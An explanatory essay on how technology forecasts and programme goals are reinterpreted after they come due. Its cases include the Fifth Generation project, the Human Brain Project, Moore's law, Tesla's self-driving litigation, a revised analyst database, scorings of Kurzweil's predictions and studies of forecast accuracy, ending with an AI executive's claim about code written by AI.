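Large programmes leave behind plans, budgets and closing reports, often written by different people. Readers can compare a programme's original goals with what its leaders claimed, after it ended, those goals had been.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, a committee of Japanese researchers and officials presented a plan for a new kind of computer at an international conference. The machine would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts, whereas ordinary computers carried out one instruction after another. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the project in 1982 and created a research institute, ICOT, to run it.

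The committee's one checkable goal was to build, in ten years, a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. These figures come from an official summary by the ICOT researcher Koichi Furukawa, which Kahaner (1993) passed on to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The wider purpose was "knowledge information processing". The AI researcher John McCarthy (1983) complained that this vague term let people promise important advances towards artificial intelligence without committing themselves to a particular level of performance.

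The foreign press described the Fifth Generation project in grander terms. The Los Angeles Times (1989) called it a multibillion-dollar campaign to build a machine that could "think, talk and respond to voice commands". It also overstated the cost, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was ending well short of its aims and that Japanese computer makers did not want the technology it had produced.

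Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed ICOT's research, said in 1992 that the 1981 conference and the first reports had given the world an exaggerated image of the project, according to KubeDojo's unsigned history, *The Japanese Threat*. Bibel (1992) agreed in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the public had taken a vision to be the final targets.

Fuchi had stated the narrower aim well before the outcome. He told the American magazine *Creative Computing* (1984) that the project's purpose was to develop basic technology. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) wrote that the project "proposes basic technologies" for future systems, including translation systems. McCarthy's complaint also supports Fuchi's account, because McCarthy, a well-informed outsider, had looked for a firm promise of intelligent machines in 1983 and hadn't found one.

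But the organisers also helped create the grand version. According to KubeDojo, the planners dropped machine translation and most pattern recognition from the practical goals shortly before the launch. If so, the early reports described ambitions that the organisers had really held. MITI also chose the name "fifth generation", which implied that existing computers would soon be obsolete. American companies took the threat seriously enough to form a research consortium, according to the New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. In the same article, Fuchi is quoted as saying that critics now attacked the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". He may have been repeating the critics' view, but he did not dispute there that the goals were grand. His defence is therefore a fair account of what ICOT worked on, but it is less fair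 about where the exaggerated image came from.

The project did fairly well when judged by the narrower aim. ICOT built workstations, a programming language for parallel machines, an operating system and several parallel computers. In August 1992, Uchida and Fuchi announced in *Preface* (1992) that they had solved most of the technical problems and completed the prototype. Kahaner also quotes a more cautious official at the foundation that had organised the planning, who wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

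Furukawa's figures suggest the same. He expected that a circuit board would eventually make about 20 million inferences a second, 100 times as many as a board in ICOT's newest machines. Each of those boards held one processor, so a processor made about 200,000 inferences a second, and 1,000 processors would make 200 million if they lost no time coordinating. That is within the target range but near the bottom. Furukawa still placed a machine that could make a billion inferences a second in the future.

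While preparing his evaluation of the project, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, whose work had influenced ICOT's programming language, reread a report he had written on it ten years earlier. He remembered nothing of what it said, and it made him change his presentation. In *Report* (Shapiro 1992), he quoted the goal as he had first understood it, which was to build systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". He then declared that the project had fully achieved its goal of an "integrated" and "useful" system. This is an easier goal, since a system can be useful without suiting the decade's major applications. He also conceded that ICOT had not shown its approach to be superior, and that the commercial applications he had hoped for had not followed.

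Bibel conceded that an economist would have to call the project a total failure, because its economic impact was probably close to zero. He thought this was the wrong way to judge basic research, and predicted that the impact would probably be enormous in the long run. He may have been right to want more time before judging the project, but he gave no date for checking his prediction.

### The Human Brain Project

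On 22 July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, adding that if he succeeded he would send a hologram to talk to the conference. Exactly ten years later, the magazine Orbiter (2019) reported that he had not succeeded, so his dated claim had failed. "Can" leaves a little room for argument, because a person can fail to do something that was possible, but Markram had also said that he was going to do it.

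By then he had repeated the claim with a later deadline. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram as its director and a promise of €1 billion. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, he said the project would be able to simulate the brain at the level of cells within a decade. Four years after first announcing a simulated brain, he still put it ten years away. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* gives a whole-brain simulation by 2023 as the goal of the funding and reports that the project did not achieve it.

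Many neuroscientists had doubted the plan from the start. In July 2014, hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow scientific focus and its management. After a mediator reported in 2015, the project dissolved the small executive committee that included Markram and concentrated more on building shared tools for other researchers.

When the Human Brain Project closed in 2023, it judged itself by a different goal. On its closing web page, it quoted a summary of its aims from 2012 that did not include a simulated brain. The aims were to "lay the technical foundation" for computer-based brain research and to catalyse a community effort towards understanding the brain, treating its diseases and building brain-like computers. The project then declared that it "has delivered".

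The 2012 wording is older than the project itself, so nobody invented it afterwards as an excuse. But a programme with hundreds of researchers could hardly fail to lay some foundation or catalyse some effort. The project had several descriptions of its purpose, and it chose one that it could claim to have met and left out the one that its director had made famous. It would surely have announced a simulated brain first if it had produced one by 2023. The record is therefore filtered, although every quoted word is authentic.

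Outside assessors judged the project more favourably than the headlines did. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits it with leading digital brain atlases, advanced simulation platforms and progress in computing hardware modelled on the brain. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that grew out of the project, calls the conclusion strongly positive in its *Independent expert report*, but it has an interest in saying so. The experts assessed scientific achievements and governance, so their praise may be deserved even though Markram's forecast was wrong.

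The project received only €607 million of the promised billion, which is a reasonable explanation for building less. But the shortfall is a weak defence of Markram's 2009 claim, because he gave a date four years before anyone had promised the money.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore revised a famous forecast without hiding his original prediction. In April 1965 he published an article about integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one chip. IEEE Spectrum's *Is This Really the Anniversary of Moore's Law* recounts that the number of components had doubled every year, from about eight in 1962 to about 64 in 1965. Moore assumed the doubling would continue for ten more years and predicted about 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 (64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536).

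In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, compared the chips that companies had made with his earlier projection that components per chip would double every year, and told a conference of engineers that it had come true. He then lowered his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his newer data included more microprocessors, which packed their components less densely than memory chips did, and he now expected a doubling every two years. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32, so his new forecast for 1985 was 1/32 of what the old rate would have given.

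This was updating in the strict sense, because the ten years covered by the 1965 article were over. The first forecast could still count as correct, and the second could be scored separately. Moore also did not exaggerate his foresight. Asked in the Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore* whether he had honestly believed the trend would last ten years, he said he hadn't had "any feeling for the precision of it".

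In the same interview, Moore objected to the popular version of his law, in which the number of transistors doubles every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," he said, and in this case the denial was true, as the 1975 conference paper proves. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* traces the figure to David House, another Intel executive, who was predicting chip performance. House reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years and the transistors also became faster, performance would double every 18 months or so. Doubling every 18 months multiplies a quantity by about 100 over ten years, so applying House's rate to the number of transistors makes Moore's ten-year forecast about three times too high.

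Moore's revised two-year rule stayed useful for decades, partly because companies worked to keep it true. Chipmakers treated it as a benchmark they had to meet to keep up with competitors, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, so its later accuracy reflects the industry's effort as well as Moore's insight. Microprocessor designers report that progress has fallen behind the rule since about 2010. According to Wikipedia, Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, cited Moore's 1975 revision as a precedent for the slowdown. That precedent supports announcing a slower rate openly, but the two-year forecast was still wrong for the years in which chips fell behind it.

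### Staff, money and publicity

Institutions may restate their goals because the people who set them have left. McCarthy noted that ICOT's researchers came on three-year loans from their companies, so few can have stayed for the whole project. But Fuchi led the research throughout, and he himself gave the new account of the project's aims. Turnover better explains the change at the Human Brain Project, where Markram lost control eight years before it closed and his successors had no personal reason to defend his deadline. This explanation of the project's closing page is an inference from the recorded departures.

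Funding cycles may have a similar effect. MITI had to negotiate the Fifth Generation project's budget with the Ministry of Finance every year. The Human Brain Project received its money in four phases, and laboratories competed for grants in each. Managers who must apply repeatedly have good reason to word their goals so that they can already show progress. The payments are documented, but nothing in these records links a particular change of wording to a particular application.

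The influence of publicity is easier to see at the end of a programme. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) shows that the institute held its evaluation behind closed doors, with Fuchi in the chair. The speakers from overseas had worked with ICOT. Shapiro still criticised the project there, and KubeDojo reports that another evaluator, Hervé Gallaire, found little practical use of its results. A workshop arranged this way could easily produce flattery, though, and it is unknown whether independent evaluators would have been harsher.

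### Puffery and the safe harbour

Historians can leave an ambiguous prediction unscored, but a court has to decide whether the person suing was entitled to rely on it. American law gives companies two important defences.

The older defence is puffery, a statement too vague or promotional for a reasonable person to rely on. If the imaginary fusion company called its reactor "the future of energy", an investor could not sue on the grounds that another technology turned out to be the future. The defence does not fit well with a claim that gives a date, because a date is specific.

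For dated claims, companies rely more on the safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protects forecasts, plans and other forward-looking statements in private lawsuits by investors. A company can qualify by labelling the statement as forward-looking and attaching meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the investors lose unless they prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The fusion company could announce that it expects to supply the grid by the end of 2035 and warn that its magnets might not last. If the magnets failed, investors would probably have no case. But if the company falsely claimed to have tested the magnets already, the safe harbour wouldn't help, because that claim is about the past.

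Congress had a sensible reason for this protection, since companies would stop publishing forecasts if every missed one led to a lawsuit, and investors would know less. The protection also lets a company publish a target date with little legal risk, as long as it chooses its warnings well.

Tesla successfully used the safe harbour in a case about car production. In 2017 the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that it would soon be able to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. Tesla missed its end-of-year deadline and reached that rate in mid-2018. On 26 January 2021, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit. In the court's opinion, *Friedman v. Tesla*, Judge Daniel Collins (2021) wrote that the safe harbour covered most of the disputed statements. According to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class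 action against Tesla*, factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the court held that such disagreement was not enough on its own to show an intent to deceive.

### Tesla's self-driving claims

Since 2016 Tesla has sold an option called "Full Self-Driving" for between $5,000 and $15,000. Customers' cars with the option still need a driver to supervise them at all times. Some of the statements challenged in the lawsuits were forecasts, such as Musk's claim in January 2021 that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. Others described the present, such as the claim on Tesla's website that every car it made already had the hardware for full self-driving. The table gives the position at the end of October 2026.

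| Who brought the case | Rulings | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A judge dismissed it on 30 September 2024. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 2 December 2025. | Dismissed |
| Buyers in California | A judge allowed a class action in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit overturned that on 16 October 2026. | Back in the lower court, with the truth of the claims undecided |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | An administrative judge ruled against the name "Full Self-Driving" in December 2025. | In February 2026 the department accepted Tesla's changes to its marketing and did not suspend its licences |
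| Victims of a crash in Florida | A jury awarded $243 million in August 2025. The trial judge upheld the award in early 2026. | Tesla was expected to appeal |
| An owner in Texas | A small-claims court awarded him $10,673 in 2026. | Tesla paid |
| 88 owners in South Korea | A Seoul court rejected their claim in late October 2026. | Tesla won at first instance |
| David Waller, an owner in Kentucky | None | Filed in 2026 |

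Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reported that the judge dismissed the investors' case because the safe harbour protected some of the statements, others were too general, and others were not false when Tesla made them. Electrek, an electric-car news site, concluded from her discussion of puffery that she had agreed with Tesla's lawyers that Musk's statement about self-driving was "mere puffing". That conclusion simplifies her ruling, which rested on several grounds. Perera's *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* (2025) reported that the appeal judges held that the investors had not identified any false statement they could sue over.

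The California buyers are suing over Tesla's claim about its hardware, which is harder to defend as a forecast. Thomas LoSavio, a retired lawyer, paid $8,000 for the self-driving option in 2017, and nine years later his car could not drive itself, according to El Diario NY's *Dueños de Tesla demandan a Elon Musk por prometer conducción autónoma* (2026). In 2025 Judge Rita Lin let him sue on behalf of thousands of other buyers. She reasoned that most of them had probably seen the hardware claim, because Tesla sells directly to customers and advertises mainly through its website and Musk's public statements.

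The Ninth Circuit disagreed because, as Vadum (2026) explains in *Tesla Wins Round In FSD False-Ad Suit As Court Tosses Class Certification*, every buyer of a labelled product has the label in front of them, but nobody had to visit the page with the hardware claim to buy the option. The court's question was close to the third test for a revised prediction, which is whether the audience acted on the broad reading. The court found only that the buyers couldn't prove as a group that they had all seen the claim, not that they had ignored it.

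In April 2026, Musk told investors that Hardware 3, a computer in many older Teslas, "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Tesla Hardware Promises Were False*. Waller, who bought his car in 2020, quotes the remark in his complaint. If the quotation is accurate, Musk has admitted that the website was wrong about those cars, without claiming that Tesla had meant something milder.

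The Seoul court adopted a milder meaning. According to Realtid's *Domstol*, it held that the option never promised cars that drive with no human involvement, and that buyers should have known that new functions depended on technical progress and official approval. Tesla's terms had warned that some functions might take a long time. The owners' reading was still plausible, because Musk had told reporters in October 2016 that every new car had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy", which means driving anywhere without a human. A claim about hardware isn't a contract to deliver software, so the court may have been right about what Tesla owed the owners, but that doesn't mean they misunderstood the advertising. In Sweden, Tesla now sells the function as assisted driving and states that the driver must supervise it, which is clear to new customers but doesn't change what earlier customers read.

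Tesla's court defeats also need careful reading. The Florida jury found the company 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot bent down to look for his phone. In Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the victims' lawyer said the company's misrepresentations played a part. But the jury was deciding who caused the crash, not whether a forecast was right. In Texas, Tesla failed to answer the owner's claim in time, so the judge heard only one side. Playtech.ro's *Proprietar de Tesla câștigă în instanță 9.300 de euro pentru promisiunile FSD* notes that the result sets no precedent.

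### Why "not actionable" does not mean accurate

A court finds a statement "not actionable" when the person suing cannot win over it under the law they have used. The court may decide this without examining whether the statement came true. A judge who dismisses a case at the start normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are correct and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. None of the usual reasons for dismissal shows that a forecast was right. The safe harbour can protect a date that the company missed by years, and a statement that was "not false when made" may have been an honest belief that turned out to be mistaken.

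Musk's forecast of January 2021 named a result and a year, and the year ended without the result, so the forecast belongs in his record as a miss. Neither a dismissal nor a verdict against Tesla in another case would change that, because courts also need proof that someone relied on a statement or that the speaker knew it was false, which is not needed to judge whether a forecast was accurate.

A company that wins with a puffery defence has persuaded a judge that no reasonable investor would rely on certain statements, so readers can reasonably give less weight to similar statements from that company in future. The defence doesn't show that the statements were insincere, because lawyers choose whichever arguments may win, and a chief executive may have sincerely believed a forecast that the company's lawyers later describe as too vague to matter.

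## Audits that score old forecasts and check for altered records

When a court finds a forecast "not actionable", it leaves others to judge whether the forecast was accurate, and they need a record of what the forecaster originally said. In one widely used collection of financial advice, tens of thousands of entries changed years after analysts issued them.

### A database that kept changing

Brokerage analysts advise clients to buy, hold or sell particular shares. Thomson Financial, a data company, gathered their recommendations into a database called I/B/E/S, which economists use to study how good the advice is. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven copies of the database, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Every copy began in October 1993, so any two should have agreed about the years they both covered. The researchers matched the records by brokerage,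 share and date, and counted the differences.

Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records changed from one copy to the next. Over the six comparisons, 131,413 records disappeared and 74,214 appeared. Another 23,828 lost the analyst's name, and in 15,828 the advice changed, for example from "buy" to "hold".

Thomson scored advice from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). Between the 2002 and 2003 copies, the deleted recommendations averaged 1.63, while the added ones averaged 2.45. These changes made Wall Street's past advice look more cautious just as regulators were punishing brokerages for promoting internet shares before the crash. The history became less optimistic in four of the six comparisons but more optimistic in the other two.

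An early draft of the study made it look as if firms with a reputation to protect had deliberately altered their records. According to Ritholtz (2007), in *Analyst Back Dating Scandal*, the draft reported that one brokerage had gained 234 old records, 91.5% of them sell recommendations, which multiplied its number of past sell recommendations by 20. The draft also reported that analysts' names had disappeared from some records at 85% of the 280 firms that still published research, but at none of the 89 firms that had stopped.

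Thomson's media director replied in a comment on Ritholtz's blog that the professors had misunderstood the data and that their claims were "baseless and without merit". Ten weeks later, in May 2007, the company began telling clients in confidence that errors in its handling of the data had added, dropped or altered tens of thousands of recommendations.

Ljungqvist and colleagues explain that Thomson blamed a table its clerks used to translate each firm's wording into the five-point scale. If a firm changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might type the new wording over the old, and every earlier "market perform" from that firm would drop out of the next copy. For one firm, 1,716 recommendations disappeared in September 2001 and reappeared in November 2002. This kind of mistake can bias the history unintentionally because it removes a whole category of advice at once, such as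 every "sell". Thomson also said that it had included advice from eight quantitative research groups by mistake. Removing that advice probably accounts for many of the 92,244 deletions between 2004 and 2005, so much of the largest change may have been a correction.

Careless record-keeping therefore explains much of what had looked like a cover-up, though most of the evidence for this comes from Thomson. Most of the changes to recommendations, however, were intentional. When brokerages adopted a new rating scale, some asked Thomson to restate their old recommendations on it. Thomson attributed only about a fifth of the alterations between 2002 and 2004 to its own errors in carrying out these requests. A firm may have innocent reasons for wanting a consistent scale, but if it told investors to buy a share in 1999 and the database now shows "hold", nobody can use the database to judge the advice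 that investors received.

The changes also made analysts' skill look about 20% more persistent than it was. Ljungqvist and colleagues ranked analysts by how their recommendations had performed over six months, then checked how far the best fifth beat the worst fifth over the next six months. The gap per recommendation, measured over five days, was about 3.1 percentage points on the faulty 2002 copy and about 2.6 on a corrected history.

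Other errors made analysts look worse. Shares rose by an average of 2.3% in the three days around an upgrade according to the 2004 copy, but by 3.0% according to the corrected history. A researcher with only one copy could not have detected either kind of error, which is a good reason to save a dated copy of any forecast before its outcome is known.

### Ray Kurzweil's grades

Graders can also disagree widely about an unaltered text. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He therefore claimed to have been right 86% of the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives another of his counts, in which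 he passed 102 of 108 predictions from the same book, or 94%.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted other people to grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, so he split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the discussion site LessWrong and a futurology forum. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. According to his account in *Assessing Kurzweil*, each received the statements in a different random order, so that anyone who quit early would not have graded only the first chapters. A separate group graded the predictions through Youtopia, a volunteering website. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

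Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because Kurzweil's associate Peter Diamandis had cited that list when he repeated the 86% figure in an article.

| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | Statements for 2019 | 24% |
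| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Luu and the volunteers scored different lists, so their figures of 7% and 42% don't contradict each other. The clearest disagreement is between Kurzweil and the two groups who graded his predictions for 2009.

Vague wording explains only a little of the gap. Armstrong's volunteers judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the other 12% or so. Kurzweil's score rises to 48% (42/88) if the undecided statements are excluded, and to only 54% if they all count as true. Most of the gap must come from how people read statements they thought they understood, how they divided the text, or what they believed about the technology of 2009.

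Kurzweil interpreted some of his predictions very generously. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct partly because people carried computers in their shirt pockets. But a computer carried in a pocket isn't embedded in the shirt. He also pointed to health monitors woven into underwear, which are a much better example, but hardly anyone wore them.

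He called some late predictions "essentially correct" because he had dated them by decade, not year. The book's dates are ten years apart, except for the last, so this reading has some basis. But if "2009" allowed for several years' delay, he should also have claimed less precision for the predictions that came true on time.

Kurzweil was right to complain about some of his critics. One listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out the other 139. Others marked his "translating telephone" as a failure, although translation apps for phones went on sale before the end of 2009. These complaints don't explain the volunteers' results, because Armstrong gave them every statement, though the volunteers may also have missed some new products.

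How a grader divides a text into predictions also affects the score. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer pointed out two statements that Armstrong had separated. Kurzweil had predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The statements score 50% as two predictions but zero as one prediction about the spread of intelligent roads.

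Percentage scores also don't account for how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, because many of the statements were specific. A reader asked him what the chance rate was, a question with no good answer when forecasters choose their own predictions. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions and for betting against people who made rash ones. Caplan's judgement may be excellent, but his score can't be compared with Kurzweil's. One of Armstrong's readers suggested a better test, which was to ask non-experts in advance which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with and then see who did better.

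### Failed predictions as a sample

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of AI forecasts that included 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They compared the predictions that had already failed with the whole collection and found a similar spread in how many years ahead forecasters had placed its arrival. They inferred that recent predictions were likely to be wrong in the same ways.

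According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, that inference is mistaken because predictions that have already failed are a selected sample. Suppose that thirty different people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. In each group, ten say AI is 10 years away, ten say 20 and ten say 30. By 2011, AI has not arrived.

| Year of prediction | "10 years" | "20 years" | "30 years" |
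|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 failed |
| 1990 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 still open |
| 2000 | 10 failed | 10 still open | 10 still open |
| 2010 | 10 still open | 10 still open | 10 still open |

Half of the 60 failed predictions were for "10 years", compared with a third of all the predictions. The failures skew toward shorter timelines even though the forecasters behaved identically throughout. If the failures in a real collection have the same spread of timelines as the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the later forecasters probably differed from the earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala's argument depends on the two groups being alike.

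Their conclusion could still be right for other reasons. When AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000, the predicted waiting times for AI were very similar. This may mean that forecasters paid little attention to developments in between. It is weak evidence, though, because someone who reasonably believes that AI has the same small chance of arriving every year will also predict the same waiting time every year.

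The collection probably favours bold statements, which would make early forecasters look more optimistic than they were. AI Impacts found only six statements in it from before 1980, and all six predicted AI within 30 years. If half of all forecasters predicted AI that soon, six out of six would do so by chance less than 2% of the time. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, however, the median answer was 50 years. That median is rough because the survey offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, but 63 people answered it.

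The later entries aren't a random sample either, and forecasts from people who talk to each other aren't independent evidence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

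The same person can appear several times in a database of forecasts. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and in 1970 he moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Counting both guesses records two failures from one man's view of the subject, but keeping only the first hides that he updated it.

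Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions of AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggested that AI researchers had no special knowledge of the question. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Anyone who still cites the 2012 paper to dismiss expert forecasts is relying on a result that Armstrong and Sotala no longer defend, although the correction does not prove that experts forecast better.

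### From 14% to 89%

Studies of long-range technology forecasts report success rates from 14% to 89%. Kott and Perconti (2018) summarise several of these studies in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, then add their own.

| Study | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues (2013) | Technology events up to 10 years ahead | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues (2013) | Technology events 11 years or more ahead | 14% |
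| Albright (2002) | Made in 1967 for 2000, on computers and communications | About 80% |
| Albright (2002) | Made in 1967 for 2000, in all other fields | Under about 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) | Mental health care, 30 years ahead | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology in 2020 | 76%, 81% or 89% |

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. An invention predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to arrive between 2007 and 2013. Longer forecasts did much worse even though they had a wider margin, which was four and a half years either way for a forecast made 15 years ahead.

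The study of mental health care is the only one of these with an obvious baseline. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. They got 13 right. Someone guessing by coin toss would get nine right on average, and 13 or more right about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but with so few questions it could be luck.

Kott and Perconti, both senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists graded them. A technology passed if someone, anywhere in the world, had fully tested it, put it on sale or brought it into use by 2020. Early arrivals counted as correct, so a forecaster who expected a weapon in 2020 would get full marks if it appeared in 2001. Fye and colleagues would have counted that forecast as a failure. This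 difference in rules may explain much of the gap between the 14% and 76% results.

The three scores in the military study come from three ways of giving credit. Graders could mark a forecast partly true, and the average mark was 0.76. If forecasts that were at least half true count as successes, 66 of the 81 qualify, or 81%. Seven of those were exactly half true, so requiring more than half lowers the figure to 73%. Kott and Perconti reached 89% by counting any forecast that pointed towards an area where research had advanced and was still active. A forecast of a weapon that nobody has managed to build can pass that test, so it measures whether a research topic was promising, not whether the prediction came true.

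Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. A statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would be available by then. This turned scenarios into dated claims the forecasters had not made, giving them too much blame when the technology failed to appear and too much credit when it did. One of the five sources was an adventure novel. Kott and Perconti therefore declined to rank the forecasters against each other, but they still used the combined score to argue that long-range forecasts can be quite accurate.

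Kott and Perconti made other choices that probably raised the score, though it is hard to tell by how much. They left out statements too vague to assess, such as one about the "growing role of information". Their list also contained opposing forecasts. One forecaster expected a combat aircraft with a laser that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, so one of the two was likely to be right whatever happened. They also counted only technologies that someone had predicted. They call this a profound limitation, because an army can suffer as badly from a weapon nobody foresaw as from a failed forecast.

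Their most useful result is that forecasts about sensing, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. The same rules applied to both groups, so loose grading would explain the difference only if the graders were more lenient about information technology. Albright found a similar gap in the 1967 forecasts. He suggested that computers and communications were easier to predict because their costs were already falling and their capabilities rising steadily. Kurzweil relies on the same kind of trend, but his record shows that a steady trend in computing power isn't enough to predict which products people will use or when.

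### Forecasters who grade themselves

The Army scientists had some stake in showing that Army forecasting works, but they were mostly grading other people's predictions, while many futurists grade their own. In *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, Hines marked 66% of his team's forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct. That total is close to the 86% Kurzweil gave his own predictions, and Hines judged Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound". Both may be sincere, but forecasters who grade by what they meant are likely to remember meaning something closer to what happened.

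The roboticist Rodney Brooks limits this problem by fixing more of the rules in advance. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of technology predictions with dates in three forms: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, and "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks 2020), he colours a prediction only when its outcome is clear and dates each comment he adds, so readers can separate his original claim from his later explanation.

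The wording of the dates still makes cautious predictions more likely to be scored as correct. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is correct even if the technology arrives in 2090, although a company that planned around 2030 would have learned very little from it. Someone could build an impressive record by saying "no earlier than" about everything. Brooks sometimes gives both an earliest and a latest date. Those predictions are wrong if the technology arrives too early or too late, so they are better evidence of his skill. The fairest way to judge his other predictions is to check whether informed people at the time expected the technology sooner.

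The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, uses a shorter cycle. Each edition includes predictions for the following 12 months and grades those from the previous edition. Readers still remember the predictions when the grades appear, and the forecasters have had little time to forget what they meant. But success over one year is poor evidence about forecasts for the next twenty, and the forecasters still choose both the questions and the grades. Brooks's list tests longer forecasts, but readers must wait decades for some of the answers.

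Readers can check a self-graded record by picking ten predictions at random and grading them before looking at the author's marks. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong began this way and found five predictions true to some extent, four false to some extent and one that he could not classify. Ten is a small sample, but if 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had been right by Armstrong's standards, a random ten would include five or fewer correct ones less than 1% of the time.

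## Claims by AI leaders and sceptics, followed to their due dates

A percentage score for a hundred old predictions leaves out what the forecaster said after each one failed. Several prominent predictions about AI have come due since 2021, and recordings or transcripts exist of both the predictions and the later explanations. Changing a claim can hide two kinds of failure. The prediction may only be late, or it may be wrong in substance because the event never happens or doesn't have the consequences the forecaster expected.

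### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, what AI would do to jobs. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and he expected them to become more productive as long as such tasks remained.

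The first claim was due by September 2025 at the latest. In the second, Amodei said only that something "may" happen, so he can't be marked wrong if it didn't or take much credit if it did. He gave no resolution criteria for either claim. In particular, he did not specify whose code he meant, or whether a script that someone runs once and deletes would count.

That September, Amodei said Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Only the top of that range meets the prediction. In October he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly.

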